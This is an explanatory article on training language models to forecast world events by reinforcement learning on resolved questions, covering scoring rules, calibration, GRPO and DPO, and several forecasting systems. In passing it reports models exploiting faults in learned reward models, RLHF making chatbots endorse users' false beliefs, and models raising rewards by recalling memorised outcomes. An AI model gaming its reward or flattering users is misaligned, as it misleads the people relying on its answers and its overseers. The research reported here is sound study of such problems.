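# Training language models to forecast with reinforcement learning on resolved questions

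## Forecasting questions, scores and rewards

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probabilities of future events by weighing evidence such as news reports, polls and past cases, rather than by extending a series of numbers. Typical questions are whether a government will lift a tariff or who will win an election. People have competed at this in organised tournaments for years, and researchers now train large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, to do it too. One way to train them is reinforcement learning, in which a program has the model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt and adjusts the model to favour the attempts that scored best. Forecasting suits this method because each forecast can be scored against what actually happened. Nobody has to grade the model's reasoning or know the answer when the forecast is made. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues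 (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, use outcomes that become known over time as training labels.

### The parts of a question

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the rules for deciding its answer, before anyone can score a forecast. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes a binary (yes-or-no) question on whether representatives of Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire agreement before March 1, 2026. The criteria require a written agreement intended to halt hostilities, signed by authorised representatives of both governments by February 28. Informal understandings and unilateral pauses in the fighting do not count. Official state sources or major international news outlets must confirm the agreement.

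The forecast date is December 3, 2025. A forecaster may use only information published by then. Use of later information is called leakage, and it inflates the score. The closing date is March 1, 2026, which gives a forecast horizon of 88 days. A resolver, which is a person or program with access to later news, checks the criteria and records the outcome as 1 for yes or 0 for no. The question is then a resolved question and can be used for training.

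The model receives the question, the criteria, the two dates and summaries of ten news articles from the preceding two weeks. The articles give conflicting evidence. In one, a US official says that Ukraine has agreed to a peace deal with only minor details outstanding, while in another, the European Union's foreign policy chief sees no indication that Russia is ready for a ceasefire. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a number between 0 and 1.

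A question's wording can decide its answer. Another question in the same collection is whether an India–Russia summit will confirm a new payment system for trade in rupees and roubles, and its criteria require the system to be ready for use or already in deployment. If the communiqué described the system as under discussion, the question would resolve to no, regardless of the headlines. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask authors to make the title and wording match the conditions for resolution. In training, a carelessly worded question produces a reward that pushes the model the wrong way.

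### Platforms, markets and superforecasters

Many of the questions, and most of the human forecasts that researchers compare with a model's, come from public websites. On Metaculus, members submit probabilities and the site combines them. Metaculus says it aims to be a central point for generating and aggregating predictions. GJ Open is a similar crowd-forecasting site where members can share their reasoning and compare their accuracy with the crowd's, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

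Trading on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi produces probabilities for events. In the usual arrangement for a binary question, which Levy (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a "yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to get back 60 cents for every 40 spent, so they buy, which raises the price. Levy regards market prices as the best available approximation to an event's true probability, which nobody can observe. This assumes that markets work well, an assumption that is safest where trading is heavy.

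The word "superforecaster" comes from a series of geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of online volunteers. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project's leaders, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, picked the top 2% of these volunteers each year, called them superforecasters and put them on teams together the following year. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years running, over hundreds of questions and a wide range of topics. They did not fall back towards the average, as they would have if the first year's ranking had been mostly luck.

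Comparisons between machines and superforecasters call for caution, partly because the organisers chose the 2% cut-off and, as the blog Slate Star Codex points out, nothing in the evidence shows a natural break in ability there. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) also credits the project's victory to a combination of training against cognitive biases, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and markets, the elite teams, and carefully tuned methods of combining forecasts. A machine that matches one superforecaster working alone has therefore achieved less than one that matches their combined judgment.

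### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so a score has to grade the number itself. Most of the work on training forecasters uses one of two scores. Write *p* for the forecast probability and *y* for the outcome, 1 or 0:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Log score = ln *p* if the event happens, ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

The Brier score for a binary question runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. For the log score, higher is better, and the best value is 0. Published Brier scores do not all use the same scale. The Good Judgment Project used the original version, which adds up the squared errors on "yes" and on "no". This doubles the score on a binary question, so the 50% forecaster gets 0.5.

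Both are proper scoring rules: on average, a forecaster does best by reporting the probability it actually holds. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected score for reporting *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right is due to chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for missing the true probability, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. The table gives expected scores for an event whose true probability is 0.7. It also includes the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score.

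| Reported probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

Under either proper score, a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.7. Under plain distance, the best report is 1.0, so a forecaster seeking a good score would claim certainty whenever the chance exceeded one half. Rewarding a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has the same defect. This reward measures accuracy but is not a proper score. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to expect overconfidence from models trained on it.

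The two proper scores penalize overconfidence differently. If the true probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same expected penalty under the Brier score, since both are off by 0.2. Under the log score, 0.9 is clearly worse, and the penalty for a confident wrong forecast has no upper limit. In practice, researchers cap this penalty. Turtel and colleagues keep all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, so the log score can't fall below about −6.9. Metaculus does something similar with its Baseline score, a rescaled log score on which a 50% forecast earns 0. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the best possible score on a binary question is +99.9 and the worst is −897.

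When the reward is a proper score, a model earns the highest expected reward by stating probabilities equal to the true chances, so training pushes it toward those probabilities. This holds whether or not the model has beliefs in any rich sense or can be called honest in the way a person can.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the forecasts by probability into bins, typically ten, and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

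Levy plotted the forecasts of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in this way. Events that the model gave a 60 to 70% chance happened only about half the time, and a fifth of its forecasts fell in that band. If the average forecast in the band was 0.65, the gap between forecast and outcome is about 0.15, which adds about 0.03 to the ECE.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In the test set that Turtel and colleagues used to compare scoring rules, 28.5% of 965 questions resolved to yes, so someone who answered 28.5% to every question would have an ECE of zero. The ability to rank events is usually measured by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.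 The forecaster who always answers 28.5% scores 0.5. Another who answered 51% for every event that went on to happen and 49% for all the rest would score 1 despite being badly calibrated.

The Brier score depends on both qualities. On that test set, always forecasting the base rate of 28.5% scores 0.204, while the perfect ranker scores a worse 0.240 because its probabilities are too far from 0 and 1. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.186 on the same questions before any forecasting training. A capable model reading the news thus improved on the base rate by only about 0.02, so an improvement of that size from training is substantial.

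### From a score to a training signal

A language model produces text piece by piece, with some randomness, so the same question put to it several times yields different reasoning and different probabilities. Reinforcement learning exploits this variation. The training program samples a group of rollouts on one question, each a complete attempt with its own reasoning and final number. It scores every rollout against the outcome. Then it compares each score with the group's average:

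advantage = reward − group mean

Finally, it adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The adjustment applies to all the text in a rollout, so if checking how often similar events have happened tends to lead to good forecasts, the model learns to check more often, even without being told to.

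This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method used to train most of the forecasters. Ordinary GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this step because it gives some questions more weight than others. GRPO uses the group to estimate how much reward to expect, whereas older methods train a second network to do this. Because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on the other rollouts in its group, GRPO often uses many more samples per prompt than other methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Forecasting groups have been fairly small. Turtel and colleagues used four rollouts per question in *Future-as-Label*, and Levy mostly used 16. If all the rollouts in a group give the same probability, every advantage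 is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose four rollouts on one question give probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the true probability is 0.7, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average over many such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.135 | +0.265 | −0.015 |
| 0.6 | −0.045 | +0.155 | +0.015 |
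| 0.8 | +0.075 | −0.125 | +0.015 |
| 0.9 | +0.105 | −0.295 | −0.015 |

When the event happens, the training program reinforces the 0.9 forecast most strongly, even though 0.6 and 0.8 are closer to the true probability of 0.7. When the event does not happen, it reinforces 0.5 most strongly. The scoring rule's properness is visible only in the average over both outcomes, where 0.6 and 0.8 gain and 0.5 and 0.9 lose.

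### How this reward differs from others

Developers often train chatbots on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers that this reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how this training makes a chatbot more likely to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. In forecasting, the reward depends on what happened, such as whether a ceasefire was signed, so flattery cannot raise the reward.

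Rewards in mathematics and programming are immediate and harder to game. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model with 16 rollouts per question and simple automatic checks. A rule compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and a compiler ran programs against test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that a model learns to exploit their faults during large-scale training. With this training, the model's accuracy on a well-known American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

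Forecasts, like answers in fields such as mathematics, can be checked objectively. But a correct mathematical solution always earns full marks within seconds, while a correct probability can score poorly through bad luck and can't be scored until the outcome is known.

### One noisy outcome

Levy illustrates the problem of luck with a die. The right probability for rolling a six is 1/6. If a six comes up, a rollout with a forecast of 1 gets the best possible reward, and a rollout with a forecast of 1/6 gets a bad one. If another number comes up, the forecast of 1/6 still scores lower than a forecast of 0.

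The four-rollout example shows that the useful signal can be small relative to the noise. The advantage of the 0.9 forecast is either +0.105 or −0.295, with a mean of only −0.015 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. The size of the mean advantage would equal its standard error after roughly 150 such questions, and twice its standard error after about 600.

Levy also measured how much such noise harms training, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 instead of forecasting questions. One version of the training scored a 1.5-billion-parameter model on its distance from the correct answer. A second version treated the answer as a percentage and drew a random outcome from it, which determined the model's reward. For a problem with the answer 60, the outcome was 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. A third version rewarded only correct formatting. After training, the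 first model got about 75% of the answers exactly right, the format-only model about 67.5%, and the models trained on random draws about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs.

Levy concludes that the noise did harm in most cases. Training on noisy outcomes did about four standard deviations worse than training on exact answers, which supports the claim that noise slows learning badly. It did only one standard deviation worse than format-only training, which is weak evidence of harm. Levy added a note in October 2026 that the training divided advantages by their spread, which later research linked to poor calibration. This weakens the result further. Other groups have improved larger models' forecasts by training on outcomes alone, so noise does not always prevent improvement.

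A badly reasoned forecast can be correct by luck, just as a well-reasoned one can be wrong. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 150 attempts by leading models on 30 open Polymarket questions and checked them by hand for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes of probability. Attempts with errors picked the correct outcome about as often as attempts without. The sample of questions is small, and picking the correct side is a cruder test than a Brier score, which might have distinguished a careless 95% forecast from a careful 65% one. Still, a reward based on one outcome would have reinforced many of the flawed attempts.

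### The wait for an answer

Feedback lag, the delay between a forecast and its reward, can add years to a training run. Turtel and colleagues trained their models for 200 steps on questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days. If each step had used new questions and the next step had waited for their answers, the run would have taken almost four years with a horizon of seven days throughout, or about 49 years with a horizon of 90 days. Researchers mostly avoid the wait by using questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff and hiding all later news from it. Those who train on questions that are still open have to work around the delay.

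Another approach is to replace the outcome with the current market price, which is available immediately and does not jump to 0 or 1 by chance. Levy rewarded models for coming close to this price on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. On a measure of closeness to the market, where the maximum is zero, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from −1.66 to −0.42, passing the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at −0.62. But a model that learns to reproduce prices learns the market's mistakes along with its knowledge. The result also does not show that the model could forecast better than the traders, because it was scored only on closeness to the market.

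Chai and colleagues base the reward on a judge's grades instead of the outcome. The judge, another language model, grades each stretch of research on its searches, evidence, inference, probabilities and record-keeping, without knowing what happened. Their 35-billion-parameter forecaster reached a Brier score of 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, better than the larger models they tested but worse than a human reference score of 0.134. Their main comparison includes no copy of the forecaster trained on outcomes, so it does not show which reward works better. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues object to judges on principle, arguing that a judge with the same information as the forecaster adds no new information about the world and can pass on its own biases. Outcomes do add new information, but each is a single noisy answer that arrives late.

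## The 2024 retrieval system and fine-tuning on selected forecasts

Before researchers applied reinforcement learning to forecasting, they trained language models on resolved questions in two simpler ways. They had a model imitate forecasts that had turned out well, or showed it which of two forecasts had come closer to the outcome. Both methods use outcomes only to select or rank texts that a model wrote before training began, which limits what the model can learn.

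### Autocast

Much of the early work used Autocast, a dataset that Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. It contains 6,707 questions from Metaculus, GJ Open and CSET Foretell, about 3,700 of which had resolved. It also includes more than 200 gigabytes of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by date so that the search program can leave out anything published after a question closed or resolved. Zou and colleagues tested their models on questions that resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022.

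The best model answered 65.4% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, far below the 92.4% for the crowd's last forecast before each question closed. Guessing would give 50%. News helped somewhat, since a model of the same size without it reached 60.0%.

Calibration was even worse. The largest model trained only on outcomes had a calibration error of 40%, compared with 8% for the crowd. Another model, trained to predict the average of the outcome and the crowd's daily forecast, had an error of 17%. The two models also differed in design, so the crowd's forecasts may not explain the whole improvement, but researchers used the idea of blending them in again two years later. In the meantime, *AutoCast++* (2023) improved the selection of articles, but this raised accuracy only to 67.9%.

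### From a question to a forecast

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, replaced these small models with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked for written reasoning and a probability instead of just an answer. They gathered 5,516 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, GJ Open, the forecasting site INFER, and the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold. The 914 test questions all opened after June 1, 2023, which was after the knowledge cutoffs of the system's models. The 3,762 training questions and the 840 validation questions, used for choosing settings, had all resolved by then. To check for leakage, the researchers asked the models about 20 major events from the summer of 2023. The answers either disclaimed knowledge of the event or were made up.

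Without news, language models were poor forecasters. The best of the 14 tested, GPT-4-1106-Preview (a late-2023 version of GPT-4), had a Brier score of 0.208 on the test set. Most did worse than the 0.234 they would have scored by answering every question with 37%, the overall share that resolved to yes.

The system therefore starts by searching for news articles. GPT-4 writes the search queries from two prompts, one of which tells it to break the question into sub-questions first. For a question about an election, the direct prompt produces searches for polls, and the sub-questions produce searches for campaign finances and economic indicators. The system sends the queries to Google News and NewsCatcher and takes the top ten articles for each query, using only those published between the question's opening and the forecast date.

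Many of these articles are irrelevant. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, rates each one from 1 to 6 based on its title and first 250 words, and the program discards anything rated 3 or lower. GPT-3.5 then summarizes each remaining article in at most 100 words, keeping the details relevant to the question. The forecasting model receives the 15 most relevant summaries. Following its prompt, the model restates the question, lists reasons for "no" and for "yes", rates their strength, weighs them, and gives a first probability. It then considers whether that probability is too confident or not confident enough, and how often such events happen, before giving a final one.

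The system collects six forecasts in this way, three from GPT-4-1106-Preview under different prompts and three from a fine-tuned GPT-4. It averages them after halving the weight of the forecast furthest from the median. If the six were 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.80, the plain average would be 0.37 and the system's average would be 0.32. On the validation questions, averaging improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.168 to 0.165.

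The system makes up to five forecasts per question, close together at first and then further apart. For a question open for 70 days, they fall roughly on days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. Halawi and colleagues calculated the dates from the scheduled close and dropped any that fell after the question resolved. Spacing the dates between the opening and the resolution date would have revealed part of the answer, because a question on whether something will happen by a deadline resolves early only if it does happen.

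### Training on forecasts that beat the crowd

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Halawi and colleagues thought that training directly on outcomes could damage calibration, and people have written down little high-quality reasoning about forecasts, so the researchers had language models write examples of good forecasting. For each training question and date, the program retrieved two sets of articles and gave each set to both GPT-4-1106-Preview and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 with each of four prompts, producing 16 forecasts with reasoning. The program kept only the forecasts with better Brier scores than the crowd's on the same date.

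In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the chosen texts word by word. The researchers used GPT-4-0613, an older version, because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning of the newer one. They gave the model the question and the article summaries but not the step-by-step instructions, so it had to learn which reasoning suited which question.

The selection rule is flawed because it fills the training set with overconfident forecasts that happened to be right. A sample beats the crowd on a question if it is closer to the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. Suppose the crowd gives an event a probability of 0.7, which is exactly right, and a sample gives 0.95. The sample's expected Brier score is worse, at 0.27 against the crowd's 0.21, but the sample beats the crowd whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. A sample of 0.45, which is equally far from the true probability,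 beats the crowd only three times in ten.

Halawi and colleagues added two safeguards against this. They discarded any forecast more than 0.15 away from the crowd's, and they replaced the final number in each remaining example with the average of the model's forecast and the crowd's. In the example, the first safeguard removes the sample of 0.95. A sample of 0.8 is kept if the event happens, but the model is trained to answer 0.75. Some bias remains. If samples of 0.6 and 0.8 are equally common, the average answer in the training set is 0.72 instead of 0.7.

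The safeguards exclude any answer that differs from the crowd's by more than 0.075, so the training set has no examples of forecasts that disagree sharply with the crowd and are right. The method also works only where a crowd forecast exists. Of 73,632 forecasts, 13,253 passed the selection, and the researchers trained GPT-4-0613 on the most recent 6,000 to limit costs.

### How close the system came

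On the test set, the system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149. The crowd forecast is a market price or a combination of many people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than one person's. A cruder measure is how often the forecast was on the right side of 50%, which was 71.5% for the system and 77.0% for the crowd. Among platforms with more than a handful of questions, the gap in scores was widest on Polymarket, where the system scored 0.172 and the crowd 0.127. The scores were nearly equal on sports questions, at 0.175 for the system and 0.171 for the crowd, though the researchers warn that differences between topics may be noise.

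They also ran the system with parts removed, to find out where its accuracy came from.

| Version | Brier score on the test set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4-0613 only | 0.182 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only | 0.183 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview only, without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview only, without fine-tuning or news | 0.206 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

News improved the score by 0.020, and using the fine-tuned model improved it by another 0.007. The standard errors are 0.002 to 0.003, but Halawi and colleagues say these are probably too small because repeated forecasts on the same question are not independent.

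The comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning either. The fine-tuned models are older than the model without fine-tuning, and the table does not show how GPT-4-0613 or GPT-3.5 performed with the same news but no fine-tuning. The result for GPT-3.5 suggests that the effect on a weak model may be large. Without news or fine-tuning, versions of GPT-3.5 had scored between 0.237 and 0.274, about the same as answering 50% every time. With news and fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 slightly outperformed the newer GPT-4 that had not been fine-tuned.

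Later in 2024, *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* claimed human-level performance from a small group of tool-using agents without fine-tuning. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) raises doubts about training on selected reasoning, though on a related task, predicting how ideas in AI research turn out. It reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from about 51% to 77% after fine-tuning on bare outcomes, but fell to 48% after fine-tuning on a selection of its own reasoning. That experiment did not use a human crowd to select the reasoning. It also measured accuracy, so it does not address Halawi and colleagues' concern that training on outcomes harms calibration.

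### Where the system beat the crowd

The paper's claim that its system surpassed the crowd applies to a subset of forecasts. On the validation questions, the system did best relative to the crowd when the crowd's probability was between 0.3 and 0.7, on the first three of the five dates, and when the search had found at least five relevant articles. When the crowd's probability was between 0.3 and 0.7, the system scored 0.199 and the crowd 0.246.

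On the test set, that advantage shrank to 0.238 for the system against 0.240 for the crowd. When all three conditions were met, as they were for 22% of the forecasts, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247, with standard errors of 0.005 and 0.004. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the system and the crowd did here. Selecting for an uncertain crowd also leaves out the questions on which the crowd gained its lead. When people were nearly sure that something would not happen, the system still tended to hedge, which the researchers tentatively attributed to the safety training that makes chatbots cautious.

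The system was somewhat useful as a supplement to the crowd forecast. A weighted average that gave the crowd four times the system's weight scored 0.146, compared with 0.149 for the crowd alone. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) say that such methods approached human accuracy "on selected question sets". This description is fair, since the system alone trailed the crowd by 0.03 overall.

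### Learning from ranked pairs

In early 2025, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) presented a method that doesn't need crowd forecasts. Turtel and colleagues collected 12,100 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. The 9,800 training questions resolved between July 1 and December 15, 2024, and the 2,300 test questions between December 25, 2024 and January 23, 2025. They trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek R1. The news search and the prompt for Phi-4 came largely from Halawi and colleagues.

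For each training question, the model wrote out its reasoning and a forecast. It then tried again, up to four times, until it produced a different number. Questions for which it never produced one were dropped, leaving 9,427 pairs of forecasts. In each pair, the program ranked the forecast closer to the outcome higher. For example, if the event did not happen, a forecast of 4% ranked above one of 8%.

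The training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), makes the higher-ranked text more likely and the lower-ranked one less likely, measured against the model before training. It minimises, over all pairs,

loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − ln(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)) ] )

Here *w* is the winning text and *l* is the losing one. π is the probability the model in training gives a text, and π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which was 0.1 in this experiment, controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The method needs no separate reward model and no new samples.

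Turtel and colleagues trained a control version of each model on the same pairs with the rankings shuffled at random, to test whether any improvement came merely from the thousands of news summaries in the training data.

| Model | Before training | Random rankings | True rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek R1 (14B) | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

All figures are Brier scores on the test set. Learning from the outcomes improved each model's score by about 0.015, and the differences from the controls are statistically significant. Phi-4 gained a further 0.007 even from random rankings. The researchers suggest that it learned from the news, because its knowledge ended earlier. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model without this training, scored 0.196, so the two small models roughly matched it. Turtel and colleagues did not compare them with market prices, so the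 study doesn't show how far they were from human forecasters.

The gain is harder to interpret because the researchers gathered news 14 days before each question resolved, which ties the forecast date to the resolution date. Halawi and colleagues had warned against this. The prompt also gave the model the current date and the closing date. If that closing date was the scheduled one, a long gap between the two dates would have hinted that the event was about to happen. A model could learn to use this hint from training on true outcomes, but not from training on random rankings. In their next experiment, Turtel and colleagues drew the forecast date at random between a question's opening and its scheduled close.

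### What a ranking leaves out

The DPO loss depends on the order of the two forecasts, not on their probabilities. Ranking by plain distance from the outcome therefore has the same effect as ranking by Brier score or log score, and the properness of those scores is lost. If an event has a true chance of 0.7 and the two forecasts are 0.7 and 0.95, the overconfident forecast wins the comparison seven times in ten. If the model met this pair many times, the loss would be lowest where σ equals 0.7. With β at 0.1, the model's odds of writing the 0.95 text rather than the 0.7 text would then have grown by a factor of (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. Actual training stops far short of this, but it pushes the model in that direction.

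After training, 32.8% of the DeepSeek model's forecasts were within about 0.22 of the outcome, up from 23.2%. The share that missed by more than about 0.71 also rose, from 7.5% to 8.5%. Phi-4's forecasts changed in the same way. More extreme forecasts scored better on this test set, probably because the untrained models' forecasts were too close to 50%. Turtel and colleagues report no calibration measure, so some of the gain may have come from more extreme numbers rather than from better identifying which events were likely.

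In direct reinforcement learning with the Brier score as reward, the reward depends on the size of the error. Over ten questions like the one above, the forecast of 0.95 beats 0.7 by 0.0875 on each of the seven where the event happens, or 0.61 in total. It loses by 0.4125 on each of the other three, or 1.24 in total. The reward therefore favours 0.7, although 0.95 wins more often. Supervised fine-tuning on selected forecasts treats narrow and wide wins over the crowd alike and leaves the failures out of the training data, so Halawi and colleagues had to control overconfidence with separate rules.

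Neither method also generates new samples during training. Turtel and colleagues' models trained on the same pairs four or five times, and each pair showed how the model had forecast before training. Halawi and colleagues' examples came from different models. If a model grows overconfident during such training, nothing in the data corrects it, because no example contains its new mistakes. Under GRPO, the current model answers each new batch of questions, so its latest errors lower its reward. Halawi and colleagues had suggested a partial remedy in which the fine-tuned model writes new examples, the best are selected, and the process repeats.

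The split between searching and reasoning lasted longer. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) traces it to the 2024 system and notes that later researchers who trained on outcomes kept it, fixing the articles for each question in advance. A model trained this way learns to weigh the evidence it receives but not to look for better evidence. Turtel's group kept the fixed articles when it turned to direct reinforcement learning later in 2025, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The group used the negative Brier score as the reward and kept DPO as a baseline.

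## Lightning Rod Labs' 14-billion-parameter forecaster

Turtel and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the small DeepSeek R1 model they had earlier trained on ranked pairs. DeepSeek made it by training an existing 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, on about 800,000 samples from the full-sized R1, so it already wrote out its reasoning before answering. Training it to forecast took about three days on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, which the researchers consider realistic for many university groups. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells custom forecasting models, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

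### Questions and headlines

Polymarket supplied 10,000 yes-or-no training questions. The researchers drew each forecast date at random, and the search service Exa.ai supplied news headlines from before that date. In a second set of runs, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles, and sorted all the questions by date. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes all 110,000 as Polymarket events, but the final version of Turtel and colleagues' paper, published in November 2025, counts only the original 10,000 as Polymarket questions. Ten of every eleven training questions in the larger runs therefore came from a different source than the test questions.

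The test set consists of 1,265 Polymarket questions, such as whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on February 19, whether London's highest temperature on February 16 would be between 37 and 38°F, and whether Southampton would win on February 25, 2025. Every test forecast is dated after the last training question resolved, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

The researchers also guarded against the kinds of leakage that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes. They kept only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, since questions that resolve early lean towards "yes". They had OpenAI's o3 model look for news that revealed later events and dropped the questions it flagged. They left out questions nobody had traded on, since these had no meaningful market price to compare with.

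### One pass in date order

The reward was the negative Brier score. In training, a response with no readable probability got −1, the same as a completely confident forecast that turned out wrong, so the model could never gain by failing to answer. In testing, the researchers scored such a response more leniently, as a forecast of 50%.

Turtel and colleagues trained the model on each question once, in chronological order. They found that repeating questions led to severe overfitting, because on a second pass the model can raise its reward by recalling an outcome from training, such as a Southampton loss, without using the headlines. Chronological order helps for a similar reason. If the model trained on a question about the winner of an election before one about the same race from a month earlier, it could already have learned the result.

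The paper gives no figures on the overfitting. There is some evidence that the rule need not be strict. *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites this experiment for its set-up but makes two passes over 1,024 questions, with 32 forecasts per question in each pass. Most of the improvement comes in the first pass, and the second seems to add a little without doing much harm. The recipe adjusts only a small set of added weights, which may limit how much the model can memorise.

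Because no question is repeated, training for longer requires more questions. The 100,000 generated questions helped because 10,000 questions, even with four rollouts each, give the model only 10,000 noisy outcomes to learn from.

### How four algorithms treat a large error

Turtel and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with three alternatives. Modified GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. ReMax subtracts a second network's estimate of the expected reward, which that network learns during training. DPO, the method from their previous experiment, uses only the ranking of two forecasts.

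The choice matters most for forecasts that are nearly always right and occasionally very wrong. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and four rollouts give it probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The forecast of 0 does slightly better than the others when the event does not happen, and much worse when it does. The event is nine times as likely not to happen as to happen, so training discourages the forecast of 0 only if the penalty is more than nine times the gain.

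| Method | Advantage of the 0 forecast if the event does not happen | Advantage if it happens | Penalty divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.82 | −1.22 | 1.5 |
| Modified GRPO | +0.013 | −0.162 | 12.3 |
| ReMax | +0.096 | −0.904 | 9.5 |
| DPO | wins each comparison | loses each comparison | about 1 |

The ReMax row assumes that the baseline has settled at −0.096, the average reward for these four forecasts. Only the last column can be compared across methods, because the learning rate and other settings also affect the size of each update.

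Modified GRPO and ReMax correctly discourage the forecast of 0, but ordinary GRPO reinforces it. Ordinary GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which in this group is about eight times larger when the event happens, and this removes most of the extra penalty for forecasting 0 in that case. DPO has the same problem.

ReMax keeps the full size of the error, but its advantages also depend more on luck. The baseline here is fixed before the outcome is known, so when the unlikely event happens, all four rollouts get a negative advantage, including the most sensible one. In modified GRPO, the group mean changes with the outcome, which cancels the luck that the rollouts share. The original ReMax also avoids this problem. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), its baseline is typically the reward of the response the model produces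 by always picking the most likely next word. That response is scored against the same outcome as the rollouts.

Large errors can also destabilise training, which is one reason to normalise rewards. Turtel and colleagues point out that the risk is smaller here because a Brier score can't exceed 1.

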